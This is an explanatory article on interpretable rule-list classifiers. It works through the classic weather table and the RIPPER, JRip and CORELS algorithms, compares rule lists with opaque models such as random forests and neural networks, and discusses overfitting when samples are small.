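# Interpretable rule lists and opaque classifiers: accuracy, explanation and the problem of small samples

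## Rules, opaque models and the data they learn from

A classifier is a procedure that uses a description of a case to assign it to one of a fixed number of classes. For example, it might classify an email as "spam" or "not spam", or a loan applicant as "will repay" or "will default". A rule list is a classifier made of a few if-then statements, which a person can read from top to bottom and apply by hand. Many other classifiers in use today pass each case through hundreds of decision trees, or through a neural network with a very large number of numerical weights, and nobody can follow how they reach their answers. Computer programs build both kinds of classifier from examples.

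### Fourteen mornings and two rules

A very small table of fictitious data has been used for forty years to show how such programs work. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) presents it as a record of Saturday mornings, each suitable or unsuitable for some unspecified activity, which later textbooks turned into a game. Each row is a case, the columns from outlook to windy hold its features, and the last column gives its class.

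| Row | Outlook | Temperature | Humidity | Windy | Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sunny | hot | high | false | no |
| 2 | sunny | hot | high | true | no |
| 3 | overcast | hot | high | false | yes |
| 4 | rainy | mild | high | false | yes |
| 5 | rainy | cool | normal | false | yes |
| 6 | rainy | cool | normal | true | no |
| 7 | overcast | cool | normal | true | yes |
| 8 | sunny | mild | high | false | no |
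| 9 | sunny | cool | normal | false | yes |
| 10 | rainy | mild | normal | false | yes |
| 11 | sunny | mild | normal | true | yes |
| 12 | overcast | mild | high | true | yes |
| 13 | overcast | hot | normal | false | yes |
| 14 | rainy | mild | high | true | no |

Nine mornings are "yes" and five are "no", so a classifier that ignored the weather and always predicted "yes" would be right 9 times in 14, or 64% of the time. This rule list is right every time:

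1. If humidity is high and outlook is sunny, then no.
2. If outlook is rainy and windy is true, then no.
3. Otherwise yes.

A rule's conditions are tests such as "humidity is high", and the rule applies only when all of them hold. If a feature is a number, the condition compares it with a threshold, as in "humidity is above 83". The last line of the list is the default rule, which classifies every case that no earlier rule covers.

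A rule's coverage is the number of cases that satisfy its conditions, and its precision is the share of those cases it predicts correctly. The sunny-and-humid rule covers rows 1, 2 and 8, all "no", so its coverage is 3 and its precision 3/3. The rainy-and-windy rule covers rows 6 and 14, also both "no". The default rule applies to the remaining nine rows. Precision is hard to interpret without coverage. Fürnkranz (2012), in *Rule Learning in a Nutshell*, compares a rule that covers one case with a rule that covers 99, neither with an error so far. One error on a new case would cut the first rule's precision to 0.5 but the second's only to 0.99. A single rainy, windy morning labelled "yes" would cut the rainy-and-windy rule's precision from 1 to 2/3.

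*Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) gives the formal definition of a rule list, using the older name "decision list". A list is a sequence of pairs $(f_1, v_1), \dots, (f_r, v_r)$, where each $f_j$ is a set of conditions joined by "and", each $v_j$ is a class, and $f_r$ is always true. The list assigns a case $x$ the class $v_j$ for the smallest $j$ at which $f_j(x)$ holds. Rivest suggests reading a list as a general pattern with exceptions, which come first. The weather list reads naturally this way, as "play, unless it is sunny and humid or rainy and windy".

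The meaning of a rule therefore depends on its place in the list. TechTarget's *Simple data mining examples and datasets* gives a longer list for the same table, with the same two "no" rules followed by "if outlook is overcast, yes", "if humidity is normal, yes" and a default of "yes". (The last three all predict "yes", so one default rule can replace them.) Taken alone, the rule about normal humidity covers seven rows and gets one wrong, row 6, which is a rainy and windy morning. In its place in the list, it covers only four rows and makes no mistakes, because the rainy-and-windy rule has already classified row 6.

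The rules in a rule set have no order, and more than one may apply to a case. If the longer list is treated as a rule set, two rules that disagree apply to row 6, and someone has to choose how to settle the conflict. Fürnkranz describes two methods, which give opposite answers here. The first adds up the training cases of each class covered by the rules that apply. The rainy-and-windy rule covers two "no" cases and the normal-humidity rule covers six "yes" and one "no", so "yes" wins by 6 to 3, which is wrong. The second averages the proportions, which gives "no" a share of (1 + 1/7)/2, about 0.57, and the right answer. A reader could not tell from the rules alone which answer to expect. The three-line list avoids the conflict because no morning is both sunny and rainy, and its two "no" rules could be swapped without changing any prediction.

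### Fitting the table and predicting the next morning

A program builds a classifier from cases called training data. Classifying those cases correctly is easy and proves little about how the classifier will do on new ones. The four features of the weather table allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 different mornings, and the table contains 14 of them. The three-line list classifies all 14 correctly, but so does a classifier that has one rule for each of the nine "yes" rows, with each rule repeating all four features of its row, and a default of "no". For the 22 mornings not in the table, this second classifier always predicts "no", while the three-line list predicts "yes" for 15 of them, and we can't tell from the table which classifier is better.

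A model overfits when it fits accidents of the training data that do not recur in new cases. Pruning removes conditions or rules to reduce overfitting. A reader can sometimes spot overfitting. TechTarget shows a decision tree built from 40 Canadian labour contracts. When the working week is more than 36 hours, the tree rates a contract bad if the employer pays nothing towards the health plan, good if the employer pays half, and bad if the employer pays in full. This pattern is almost certainly an accident of which 40 contracts were in the data.

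A more dependable check uses test data, which are cases whose class is known but which were not used in training. Fürnkranz works through a list, learned from 18 people, that predicts what car a person drives. It is right for 17 of the 18, but for only 5 of 6 people held back for testing. Accuracy typically drops in this way on new cases, though six are far too few to measure the drop. Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. It splits the data into parts, commonly ten, and tests each part with a classifier trained on the others. With 14 rows, one can hold out a single row at a time and train 14 times. The 14 rounds may well produce several different lists, so the resulting accuracy figure describes the method of building lists more than any one list.

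### What makes a model opaque

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two meanings of "black box": a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and a function that its owner keeps secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest, is a black box at least in the second sense. Publishing the formula would end the secrecy, but it would not help with an opaque model, whose route from input to prediction a person cannot follow even when every number is available.

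Tree ensembles can be opaque even though each tree in them is readable. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a class. A random forest, the best-known ensemble, grows many such trees, each from a random resample of the rows and with random subsets of the features, and takes a majority vote of their predictions. With 500 trees, the prediction for a single case depends on 500 paths, and there is generally no short way to explain why the vote was 270 to 230. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2019) write in *Advances in Machine Learning for the Behavioral Sciences* that the gain in accuracy comes with a substantial loss of interpretability.

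Even the individual parts of a neural network are unreadable. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Suppose a network takes the weather table as ten yes-or-no inputs, one for each possible value of each feature, and has ten units between the inputs and the output. It has 121 adjustable numbers for 14 rows, and none of them need correspond to anything a person could say about a morning. Networks in practical use are many orders of magnitude larger.

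Sets of rules also become harder to read as they grow. TechTarget gives a set of 15 rules that sorts irises into three species by four measurements, and calls it "very cumbersome". Rudin, citing the old finding that people can hold about seven things in mind at once, treats readability as a matter of degree. A list of 200 rules would be opaque for most purposes.

A short rule list serves as its own explanation. Row 8 gets "no" because the morning is sunny and humid, and that is the entire computation. For an opaque model, the usual substitute is a post-hoc explanation, an account of its prediction that a second method produces after training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists the common forms, including scores for each feature's influence and simpler stand-in models. Rudin objects that such an account must be wrong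 somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one could replace the model. Both kinds of explanation cover only how the classifier works, so they don't establish why people stay in on humid days.

### Other models that a person can read

Rules have several readable relatives, and the weather table is small enough to try them on.

To grow a decision tree, Quinlan's program ID3 picks as its top question the feature that most reduces uncertainty about the class. With nine "yes" and five "no" rows, that uncertainty is

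$$-\tfrac{9}{14}\log_2\tfrac{9}{14}-\tfrac{5}{14}\log_2\tfrac{5}{14} = 0.940 \text{ bits.}$$

Splitting by outlook reduces entropy by 0.246 bits, compared with 0.151 for humidity, 0.048 for windy and 0.029 for temperature. The finished tree tests outlook first, then humidity if it is sunny or wind if it is rainy, and it classifies all 14 rows correctly. Its five paths are equivalent to five rules that never overlap, while the list needs only two rules and a default. Kliegr and colleagues note that allowing rules to overlap often makes a smaller set possible. Rivest proved a related result for true-or-false features. Any tree that tests at most *k* features along a path has an equivalent list with at most *k* conditions per rule, but some such lists have no equivalent tree of that depth.

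A scoring system gives points for each feature and compares the total with a threshold. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that scoring systems are typically used in medicine and criminal justice, where people can memorise the points. One scoring system that classifies all 14 rows of the weather table correctly gives 1 point for sunny, minus 2 for overcast, 2 for cool, 3 for high humidity and 2 for wind, and predicts "no" at 4 points or more. But it disagrees with the rule list on five of the 22 mornings missing from the table. For example, a cool, sunny, windy morning with normal humidity scores 5, so the scoring system predicts "no", while the rule list predicts "yes".

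That scoring system uses temperature, which the rule list ignores, because no assignment of points to outlook, humidity and wind alone can fit rows 4, 6, 8 and 11. On the sunny mornings in rows 8 and 11, humid and calm means "no" while dry and windy means "yes", so humidity must carry more points than wind. On the rainy mornings in rows 4 and 6, the answers are reversed, so wind must carry more points than humidity. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of wind depends on the outlook. A generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature (how much each level of humidity contributes, how much each temperature) and lets a reader inspect each curve separately, can't fit these rows from those three features either. A rule with two conditions states an interaction directly, and Rudin and colleagues accordingly recommend trees and rules for categorical data with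 complicated interactions, and additive models for continuous data with simple ones.

Beyond such rules of thumb, it is hard to say which readable model will predict best. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared seven readable classifiers on real classification datasets and found no stable ranking. The seven included trees and additive models but no rule lists.

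### From expert systems to neural networks

Engineers wrote the first rules in working systems by interviewing specialists. By Quinlan's account, an engineer and a specialist produced a few rules a day, when a complex task could need hundreds or thousands. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of these "expert systems", called this the bottleneck, and it gave researchers a reason to learn rules from examples instead. Ryszard Michalski had designed AQ, the original program for learning rules one after another, in the 1960s. Rivest's decision lists and a learner called PRISM followed in 1987. CN2, in 1989, was the first rule learner to make a serious attempt to limit overfitting, and in 1995 William Cohen published RIPPER, which prunes each rule as soon as it has built it. Researchers then turned their attention to accuracy. Leo Breiman introduced random forests in 2001, and neural networks later transformed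 image recognition, language processing and game playing. Work on rule learning continued, and RIPPER is still widely used. The arrival of opaque models in courts and hospitals provided a new argument for learning rules.

### Two open questions

Rudin and colleagues find no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but they grant that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be extremely small, as a three-line list is. A separate question is when to believe a rule that fits few cases. The rainy-and-windy rule rests on two mornings. TechTarget counts nearly 60 patterns that cover at least two of the same 14 rows and have no exceptions, including patterns that predict columns other than the last. Some of them presumably hold only in those 14 rows, and precision can't show which ones, because it is perfect for all of them.

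## How RIPPER builds a rule list

A person can find the two "no" rules of the weather table by looking at its 14 rows. With thousands of rows, a program has to do the searching, and the best-known one is RIPPER. Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, designed it for large, noisy datasets, with up to hundreds of thousands of cases and some wrong labels. RIPPER works by sequential covering, which means it finds a rule, removes the cases the rule covers, and looks for the next rule among the remaining cases. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) still names RIPPER and CN2 as its examples of the method.

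Most of RIPPER comes from an earlier program called IREP (incremental reduced error pruning). Before IREP, a learner typically set aside part of the data, grew a complete set of rules to fit the rest, and only then deleted conditions and rules, as long as accuracy on the reserved part did not fall. Fürnkranz (1997), in *Pruning Algorithms for Rule Learning*, points out that deleting a condition from an early rule makes it cover more cases after the learner has already chosen the later rules to suit the larger set of cases it used to leave uncovered, and that pruning can't replace a badly chosen condition with a better one. The method was also slow, since its running time on noisy data grew with at least the fourth power of the number of cases.

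Fürnkranz and Widmer (1994), in *Incremental Reduced Error Pruning* (IREP), therefore pruned each rule immediately after growing it. Fürnkranz later timed both methods on recognising illegal chess positions, with 10% of the training labels reversed. With 1,000 positions, the old method took about 25,000 seconds and reached 98.0% accuracy, while IREP took 115 seconds and reached 99.6%. RIPPER keeps IREP's main loop but uses a different pruning measure and stopping test, and it revises the rules after building the full set.

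### One class at a time

RIPPER first sorts the classes from rarest to most common. It learns rules that separate the rarest class from all the others, removes every case that those rules cover, and then repeats the process for the next rarest class. The most common class gets no rules and becomes the default. In the weather table, "no" is the rarer class, so RIPPER looks only for rules that predict "no".

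Rules for the same class are alternatives, like the two "no" rules of the weather list, and their order makes no difference, but the order of the classes matters. If the table had a third, even rarer class, "postpone", RIPPER would remove the mornings covered by the "postpone" rules before learning the "no" rules from the rest. The "no" rules could then be wrong on any of the removed mornings.

When two classes are nearly equal in size, a single case can decide which of them the rules describe. An example appears in mlr3extralearners' *mlr learners classif.JRip*, a documentation page for users of the programming language R. A version of RIPPER learns there from a random 139 of 208 sonar echoes, each of which came from either a rock or a metal cylinder. The features are the echo's strength in 60 frequency bands. This sample has 66 rocks and 73 cylinders, so the rules describe rocks:

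1. If band 12 is at most 0.2237 and band 20 is at most 0.5224, then rock (covers 38, of which 3 are wrong).
2. If band 48 is at most 0.0755 and band 31 is at least 0.4161, then rock (covers 18, of which 2 are wrong).
3. Otherwise cylinder (covers 83, of which 15 are wrong).

The list misclassifies 20 of its 139 training cases (14%) and 25% of the other 69 echoes. Another version of the mlr3extralearners page shows the same program run on a different random sample, of 69 cylinders and 70 rocks. Cylinders are now the rarer class, so the rules describe cylinders, and they use different conditions.

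### Growing a rule

A new rule starts with no conditions, so it covers every case. RIPPER then adds conditions one at a time. For a feature with categories, it tries every value. For a numerical feature, it tries every threshold that occurs in the data, in both directions, which is where oddly exact numbers like 0.2237 come from. (If a case has no recorded value for a feature, it fails every condition on that feature.) The score for each candidate condition is a formula from FOIL, an earlier rule learner by Quinlan:

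$$\text{gain} = p_1 \times \left[\log_2\frac{p_1}{p_1+n_1} - \log_2\frac{p_0}{p_0+n_0}\right]$$

The rule covers $p_0$ cases inside the target class and $n_0$ outside it before the addition, and $p_1$ and $n_1$ after it. The bracket measures how much purer the covered cases have become, in bits per case. The formula multiplies that improvement by $p_1$, the number of target cases the rule still covers.

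At first the rule covers all 14 mornings, five "no" and nine "yes", so $\log_2(5/14) = -1.485$. Ten conditions are available:

| Condition | "No" covered | "Yes" covered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| humidity is high | 4 | 3 | 2.71 |
| outlook is sunny | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |
| windy is true | 3 | 3 | 1.46 |
| temperature is hot | 2 | 2 | 0.97 |
| outlook is rainy | 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| outlook is overcast | 0 | 4 | 0 |
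| temperature is mild | 2 | 4 | −0.20 |
| temperature is cool | 1 | 3 | −0.51 |
| windy is false | 2 | 6 | −1.03 |
| humidity is normal | 1 | 6 | −1.32 |

High humidity has the highest gain, $4 \times (-0.807 + 1.485) = 2.71$. Sunny mornings are slightly purer, at 60% "no" against 57%, but there are only three sunny "no" mornings and four humid ones. The decision tree program ID3 started with outlook instead. Its measure also counts the purity of the overcast mornings, which are all "yes", while FOIL's gain counts only progress towards the target class.

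The rule still covers three "yes" mornings, so RIPPER looks for a second condition among the seven humid rows. Adding "outlook is sunny" leaves rows 1, 2 and 8, all "no", for a gain of 2.42. The next best candidates, hot and windy, score 0.44 each. The rule now covers no "yes" mornings, so RIPPER stops growing it at "if humidity is high and outlook is sunny, then no".

RIPPER removes the covered rows, leaving eleven, of which only rows 6 and 14 are "no". The conditions rainy and windy tie for the highest gain, 2.28, because each covers both "no" rows and three "yes" rows. The next-best conditions have a gain of 0.46. Together, rainy and windy cover both "no" rows and none of the "yes" rows, so the second rule is "if outlook is rainy and windy is true, then no", with the conditions in either order. The remaining nine rows are all "yes", so RIPPER stops looking for rules and completes the three-line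 list with the default rule.

### Pruning it straight away

That derivation used all 14 rows to grow the rules. Before each new rule, RIPPER itself shuffles the remaining cases and puts two thirds in a growing set and one third in a pruning set. It grows the rule on the growing set, then uses the pruning set to check the effect of deleting the last condition, the last two, and so on. Because it deletes only from the end, "rainy and windy" can shrink to "rainy" but not to "windy". The order of the conditions therefore matters during pruning, even though it doesn't affect which cases the finished rule covers.

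RIPPER keeps the version with the highest value of

$$\frac{p-n}{p+n},$$

where $p$ and $n$ are the numbers of cases in the pruning set that the rule covers rightly and wrongly. This equals twice the rule's precision minus 1, so it ranks the versions by precision. If the pruning set were the whole weather table, the sunny-and-humid rule would score $3/3 = 1$ and its shortened form, "humidity is high", would score $(4-3)/7 = 0.14$. The second condition would stay.

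IREP used a different measure, $(p + (N - n))/(P + N)$, where $P$ and $N$ are the totals of the two kinds of case in the pruning set. This is the share of the pruning set that the rule classifies correctly if every uncovered case counts as belonging to the other class. $P$ and $N$ are the same for all versions of a rule, so only the difference $p - n$ affects the ranking. In Cohen's example, one rule is right 2,000 times and wrong 1,000 times, and another is right 1,000 times and wrong once. The differences are 1,000 and 999, so IREP's measure ranks the first rule higher even though the second is much more accurate. RIPPER's measure gives them 0.33 and 0.998.

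Because of this fault, more data could not bring IREP's error rate below a certain level. Cohen tested it on an artificial class defined as "*a* and *b*, or *a* and *c*, or *a* and *d* and *e*", with no wrong labels, and the error was 9.5% whether IREP learned from 100 examples or 100,000. If each feature is true half the time, the correct rule "*a* and *b*" covers 250 of every 1,000 cases and gets them all right, so the difference between right and wrong cases is 250. The shortened rule "*a*" covers 500, with about 406 right and 94 wrong, for a difference of 312, so IREP deletes *b*. The rule "*a*" then covers every member of the class, so IREP finds nothing else to learn and the 94 errors per 1,000 cases remain.

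RIPPER's measure, like precision, ignores coverage, so a rule that is right once and never wrong scores 1, higher than a rule that is right 1,000 times and wrong once. This can matter a good deal when the pruning set has five cases, though it seldom does when there are several thousand.

### Deciding when to stop

IREP stopped adding rules as soon as it produced one whose error on the pruning set was above 50%. Cohen considered this estimate very unreliable for a rule that covers few cases. A rule that is right 70% of the time and covers three cases in the pruning set has a 22% chance of getting at least two of them wrong, which would halt the program. If a class needs ten such rules, the chance that at least one of them ends the search too early is about 91%.

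RIPPER replaces this test with description length, the number of bits needed to state the rules and then the cases they get wrong. The basic building block is the cost of picking out $k$ items from a known list of $n$, when the receiver expects a proportion $p$ of them:

$$S(n,k,p) = k\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (n-k)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

RIPPER uses $\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\lVert k\rVert + S(n,k,k/n)\right]$ bits to encode a rule with $k$ out of $n$ possible conditions, where $\lVert k\rVert$ is the number of bits needed to state $k$. The factor of one half allows for features that partly repeat each other. RIPPER encodes the misclassified cases with a method from *MDL and Categorical Theories (Continued)* (Quinlan, 1995), which reported that the method gave a small but useful gain in accuracy on 25 real datasets.

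After adding each rule, RIPPER recalculates the total. It stops when no cases of the target class remain, or when the total is more than 64 bits above the smallest total so far. This margin lets it add a few unhelpful rules in case a good one follows. Cohen gives no derivation of 64. Afterwards, RIPPER goes back through the rules, beginning with the last, and deletes any whose removal makes the total smaller.

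The weather table has ten possible conditions, so a rule with two of them takes $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 7.2) = 4.1$ bits. With no rules, the list always predicts "yes", and identifying the five exceptions, the "no" mornings, among the 14 rows takes 13.2 bits. The sunny-and-humid rule takes 4.1 bits and leaves two exceptions among 11 rows, which take another 7.5, for a total of 11.6. Both rules together take 8.2 bits and leave no exceptions, so the two-rule list is the shortest of the three, 5 bits shorter than having no rules. These totals omit a few bits for stating how many exceptions there are.

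A margin of 64 bits is so large compared with these totals that it can never stop the program. Every new rule has to cover at least one more "no" morning, so there can be at most five rules, and these would take less than 35 bits even if each used all four features. The exceptions can never take more than about 14 bits, so the total stays below 50 whatever the program does.

The deletion step is only slightly stricter. If one "no" morning were left among ten, naming it as an exception would take 4.7 bits, while a two-condition rule that covered only that morning would take 4.1. By this calculation, RIPPER would keep a rule based on a single case.

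### Going back over the rules

Because IREP prunes one rule at a time, it prunes the first rule before the others exist. RIPPER compensates by returning to each rule once the list is complete, in the order it learned them, and building two alternatives to it.

RIPPER grows the replacement from an empty rule and the revision by adding conditions to the existing rule. It prunes both by choosing the deletions that give the whole list the fewest errors on the pruning set. It then tries the existing rule, the replacement and the revision in the list in turn, deletes any rules that now increase the description length, and keeps the candidate that gives the smallest description length. If this leaves some cases of the target class uncovered, RIPPER learns extra rules for them. It can repeat the whole pass, and Cohen calls the version with two passes RIPPER2.

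These passes cannot improve the weather list derived from all 14 rows. Both rules are already free of errors, and a longer revision would only take more bits to encode. The passes matter more when an unlucky split has produced poor initial rules.

### The version in common use

Most people who run RIPPER today use JRip, a rewritten version in Weka, the University of Waikato's free collection of machine-learning programs. The R package used in the sonar example calls JRip. According to Weka's *Class JRip*, the rewritten program performs about as well as the original in accuracy, size of the rule list and speed. It also avoids two apparent bugs, not identified in the documentation, that slightly affected the original's accuracy and number of rules.

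By default JRip divides the data into three parts and uses one for pruning, as Cohen did. It makes two optimisation passes, the same number as RIPPER2, and requires each rule to cover at least two cases. It shuffles the data with a fixed random seed of 1, so a second run on the same data gives the same list, though a different seed may give a different one. Classes of equal size have no defined order, which, according to Weka, explains the small remaining differences from the original RIPPER on a medical dataset with many tiny classes.

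Two other design choices in JRip directly affect how it handles small samples. It scores a pruned rule by $(p+1)/(p+n+2)$, as though every rule had already been right once and wrong once. A rule that is right once and never wrong now gets 0.67, well below the 0.998 for a rule with 1,000 right and one wrong, and a rule that covers nothing in the pruning set gets 0.5 instead of an undefined 0/0. JRip also keeps the 64-bit limit but restores a version of the test that Cohen had dropped, so it also stops when a rule's error rate reaches 50%, unless the user switches this check off.

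JRip keeps one oddity of the original RIPPER. When it calculates how many bits deleting a rule would save, it does not recalculate what the later rules would then cover. In *Class RuleStats*, the documentation for the code that does this calculation, Xu explains that the procedure is copied from the original RIPPER and wonders in a comment whether its assumption is reasonable.

### Fourteen rows with five held back

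With the split restored, RIPPER grows its first rule on nine mornings and prunes it on five. There are 2,002 ways to choose the five. The pruning set contains one or two "no" mornings in 73% of them and none in 6%. In 23%, it contains none of the three sunny and humid mornings, so even if RIPPER grows the right first rule, no case in the pruning set can confirm it.

Some splits can produce a poor classifier. Suppose rows 6, 9, 11, 13 and 14 go into the pruning set. Rows 9 and 11 are the only sunny "yes" mornings, so every sunny morning left in the growing set is "no". The program grows the rule "if outlook is sunny, then no", which makes no errors on the growing set. In the pruning set, the rule covers rows 9 and 11 and gets both wrong. It fails IREP's 50% test, so the search ends with no rules and the classifier predicts "yes" for every morning. RIPPER can recover if the sunny rule survives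 pruning and a later pass shuffles row 9 or row 11 into the growing set. The revision step will then most likely add the missing condition, "humidity is high".

The second rule is more vulnerable to the split, because it depends only on rows 6 and 14. After the first rule removes its three mornings, 11 rows remain, about seven for growing and four for pruning. Both "no" mornings fall into the growing set in 38% of the possible splits, leaving none to check the rule against. In 11% both fall into the pruning set, and the program has nothing to grow a rule from.

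In the other 51%, one is in the growing set and one is in the pruning set. If row 6 is the one in the growing set, RIPPER has to choose the rule's conditions from a single morning, which was rainy, windy and cool. In the full data, each of these conditions covers three of the nine "yes" mornings, so the choice depends on which "yes" rows happen to be in the growing set. A rule that includes "temperature is cool" will miss row 14, which was mild.

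JRip's minimum of two cases may rule out this last situation. The wording of the option suggests that the minimum applies within the growing set. If so, JRip can learn the rainy-and-windy rule only when both mornings are in that set, and in those splits the pruning set cannot confirm the rule. A user can also turn pruning off, which comes close to the derivation on all 14 rows but removes the main protection against overfitting.

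Fürnkranz observed a milder form of the same weakness. In the chess experiment, IREP was the most accurate method in the comparison with 250 or more positions. With 100 positions, it reached only 84.6%, while the older method of pruning at the end reached 91.8%. Fürnkranz blames unlucky splits that made IREP stop too early, and adds that reshuffling before each rule cannot help when a small sample contains few similar cases. Fürnkranz and Widmer had already advised against IREP for problems that need a very specific description of the class.

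### The comparison of 1995

Cohen tested each version of the program against Quinlan's C4.5rules, the established rule learner at the time. C4.5rules grows a full decision tree, turns its paths into rules, and then adds and deletes rules to shorten the description length. The 37 test problems ranged from 57 labour contracts to 5,000 DNA sequences, and included text classification, medical diagnosis and forest fire risk. Cohen used a problem's own test data where it came with some, and otherwise averaged the error rates over ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation.

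The table gives the number of problems on which each program had a lower, higher or equal error rate compared with C4.5rules, followed by the average ratio of its error rate to that of C4.5rules. A ratio above 1 means the program made more errors than C4.5rules. One dataset, on telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, distorts the averages because its error rates are close to zero, so Cohen also calculated the averages without it.

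| Program | Won–lost–tied | Error ratio | Ratio without mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL, no pruning | 17–20–0 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| IREP | 11–23–3 | 1.51 | 1.13 |
| IREP with new pruning measure and stop | 16–21–0 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| RIPPER, one optimisation pass | 20–15–2 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| RIPPER2, two passes | 21–15–1 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

IREP did little better than a program that made no attempt to avoid overfitting. The new pruning measure and stopping rule account for most of the improvement over IREP. With these two changes, the program did better than IREP on 28 problems and worse on 8. Adding one optimisation pass improved the results on 28 problems and worsened them on 7, though the typical gain was smaller.

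RIPPER2's lead over C4.5rules could easily be due to chance. A fair coin tossed 36 times comes up heads 21 or more times in about one trial in five. Cohen accordingly claimed only that RIPPER2 was competitive with C4.5rules, not that it was more accurate.

RIPPER's clear advantage over C4.5rules was speed. On an artificial problem with 500,000 cases and 20% of the labels wrong, RIPPER2 needed 61 minutes of processor time. Extrapolating from smaller samples, Cohen estimated that C4.5rules would need 79 years. RIPPER starts with a list of about the right length. On noisy data, C4.5rules takes a set of rules from its tree that grows in proportion to the number of cases, and then has to delete nearly all of them one by one.

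Cohen also divided the results by size. On datasets of at most 150 examples, the average error ratio of RIPPER2 to C4.5rules was 1.051, so RIPPER2 made about 5% more errors. On larger datasets it was 0.944, or about 6% fewer. We would expect this if small pruning sets do harm, but the evidence is weak because only eight of the 37 problems are that small, and five of those are versions of one dataset about bridges. The figure for larger datasets also includes the mushroom dataset, on which RIPPER2 made practically no errors. Calculated from Cohen's published averages, the ratio for the other 28 large datasets is about 0.98, so the two methods were nearly equal on them.

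RIPPER's design may also have been tuned to these particular problems, since Cohen arrived at the optimisation step "after some experimentation". A 1999 paper by Cohen and Singer, *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Rule Learner*, allows a partial check. It compares RIPPER with and without optimisation on 16 problems from the earlier work and 16 others. Optimisation reduced the average error from 16.70% to 15.70% on the earlier problems, but only from 17.83% to 17.75% on the others.

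The same paper describes the formulas that guide RIPPER's growing and pruning as "ad hoc", and introduces a successor, SLIPPER, which derives its formulas from a theory of how to combine many weak rules. SLIPPER gives the cases that a rule covers less weight when it looks for the next rule, instead of removing them. It also attaches a number to each finished rule and bases its prediction on the sum of the numbers for all the rules that apply. Cohen and Singer found that SLIPPER had a lower error rate than RIPPER on 20 of the 32 problems. However, a reader has to add up the numbers to get an answer from SLIPPER's rules, instead of stopping at the first rule that applies, as with RIPPER.

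## Later ways of finding short rules

RIPPER is greedy. It chooses conditions one at a time and later revises rules one at a time, so it never compares the whole list with all the alternatives. This can fail when two conditions are useful only together. Suppose a morning is "no" when it is both humid and windy or neither, and "yes" otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. Half of all mornings are "no", as are half of the humid mornings and half of the windy ones, so neither condition has any gain on its own. A greedy program will therefore choose an irrelevant feature that happens to have a slight gain in the sample.

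### CORELS and its certificate

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, a program that finds the list with the lowest possible value of

$$R = \frac{\text{misclassified training cases}}{\text{all training cases}} + \lambda K,$$

where $K$ is the number of rules before the default and the user chooses the penalty $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the predictions.

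CORELS needs two classes, true-or-false features, and a fixed set of combinations of conditions to choose from. It builds lists by adding one combination at a time, and each rule predicts the majority class of the cases that reach it.

Trying every list would take far too long, so CORELS uses a method called branch and bound. A later rule can't correct an earlier rule's mistake, so the mistakes and penalties of a partial list are a lower bound on the score of every list that begins with it. If that bound is no better than the best score so far, CORELS discards all those lists without examining them.

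For the weather table with $\lambda = 1/14$, each rule adds as much to the score as one mistake, so a list's score is its number of mistakes plus its number of rules, not counting the default. The default rule alone scores 5. A list of five rules scores at least 5 even if it makes no mistakes, so only lists of up to four rules can beat the default. In this table, 45 combinations of one or two conditions cover at least one row, and they form about 3.7 million lists of up to four rules.

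Suppose CORELS begins with the 45 one-rule lists. The best of them uses the sunny-and-humid rule and has a score of 3, one for the rule and two for its mistakes. A list that begins with "if humidity is normal, then yes" gets row 6 wrong, so its first rule already brings the score to 2. Any longer list that begins this way needs at least one more rule, which brings the score to at least 3, so it can't beat the list already found. The same argument eliminates every longer list whose first rule makes a mistake, which leaves only 19 of the 45 possible first rules. Each of the 19 can be followed by any of the other 44 candidates, giving 836 two-rule lists. One of these is the familiar list with two "no" rules and no mistakes, which has a score of 2. A list with three rules would have a score of at least 3, so the search ends after at most 882 lists. RIPPER's greedy method does equally well here,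 finding the same list when it grows its rules on all 14 rows.

Realistic problems need further shortcuts. For example, two partial lists with the same rules in a different order cover the same cases, so CORELS keeps only the order with fewer mistakes. For 1,000 candidates and up to ten rules, this lowers the maximum number of lists from about $10^{30}$ to about $3 \times 10^{24}$, and other bounds are needed to reduce the search further. On datasets with hundreds of candidates and thousands of cases, Angelino and colleagues generally found the best list within seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes. The program can explore the lists in various orders, and according to *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023), the choice of search order affects the running time but not the final score, given enough time and memory.

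A finished search provides a certificate of optimality, a proof that no list made from these candidates has a lower score on these training data with this $\lambda$. A candidate with three conditions, or a different threshold for a numerical feature, might still give a better list. A different penalty can also change which list is best. With a penalty of 2.5 mistakes per rule, the sunny-and-humid rule alone would have the lowest score, 4.5, because adding the rainy-and-windy rule corrects only two mistakes.

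The certificate covers only the training cases. Angelino and colleagues prove that every rule in an optimal list correctly classifies at least a share $\lambda$ of those cases. With 5,000 cases and $\lambda = 0.01$, each rule must classify at least 50 cases correctly. With fewer than 100 cases, the same $\lambda$ amounts to less than one case, so any rule that corrects a single mistake improves the score, and CORELS could certify a list full of such rules.

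The certificate of optimality is more useful for judging other methods. With it, we can measure how far a greedy list falls short of the best possible list on the training data. If even the best list fits badly, no list made from the same candidate rules will fit well. Angelino and colleagues asked whether courts needed a secret tool like COMPAS, and CORELS found a three-rule list that predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

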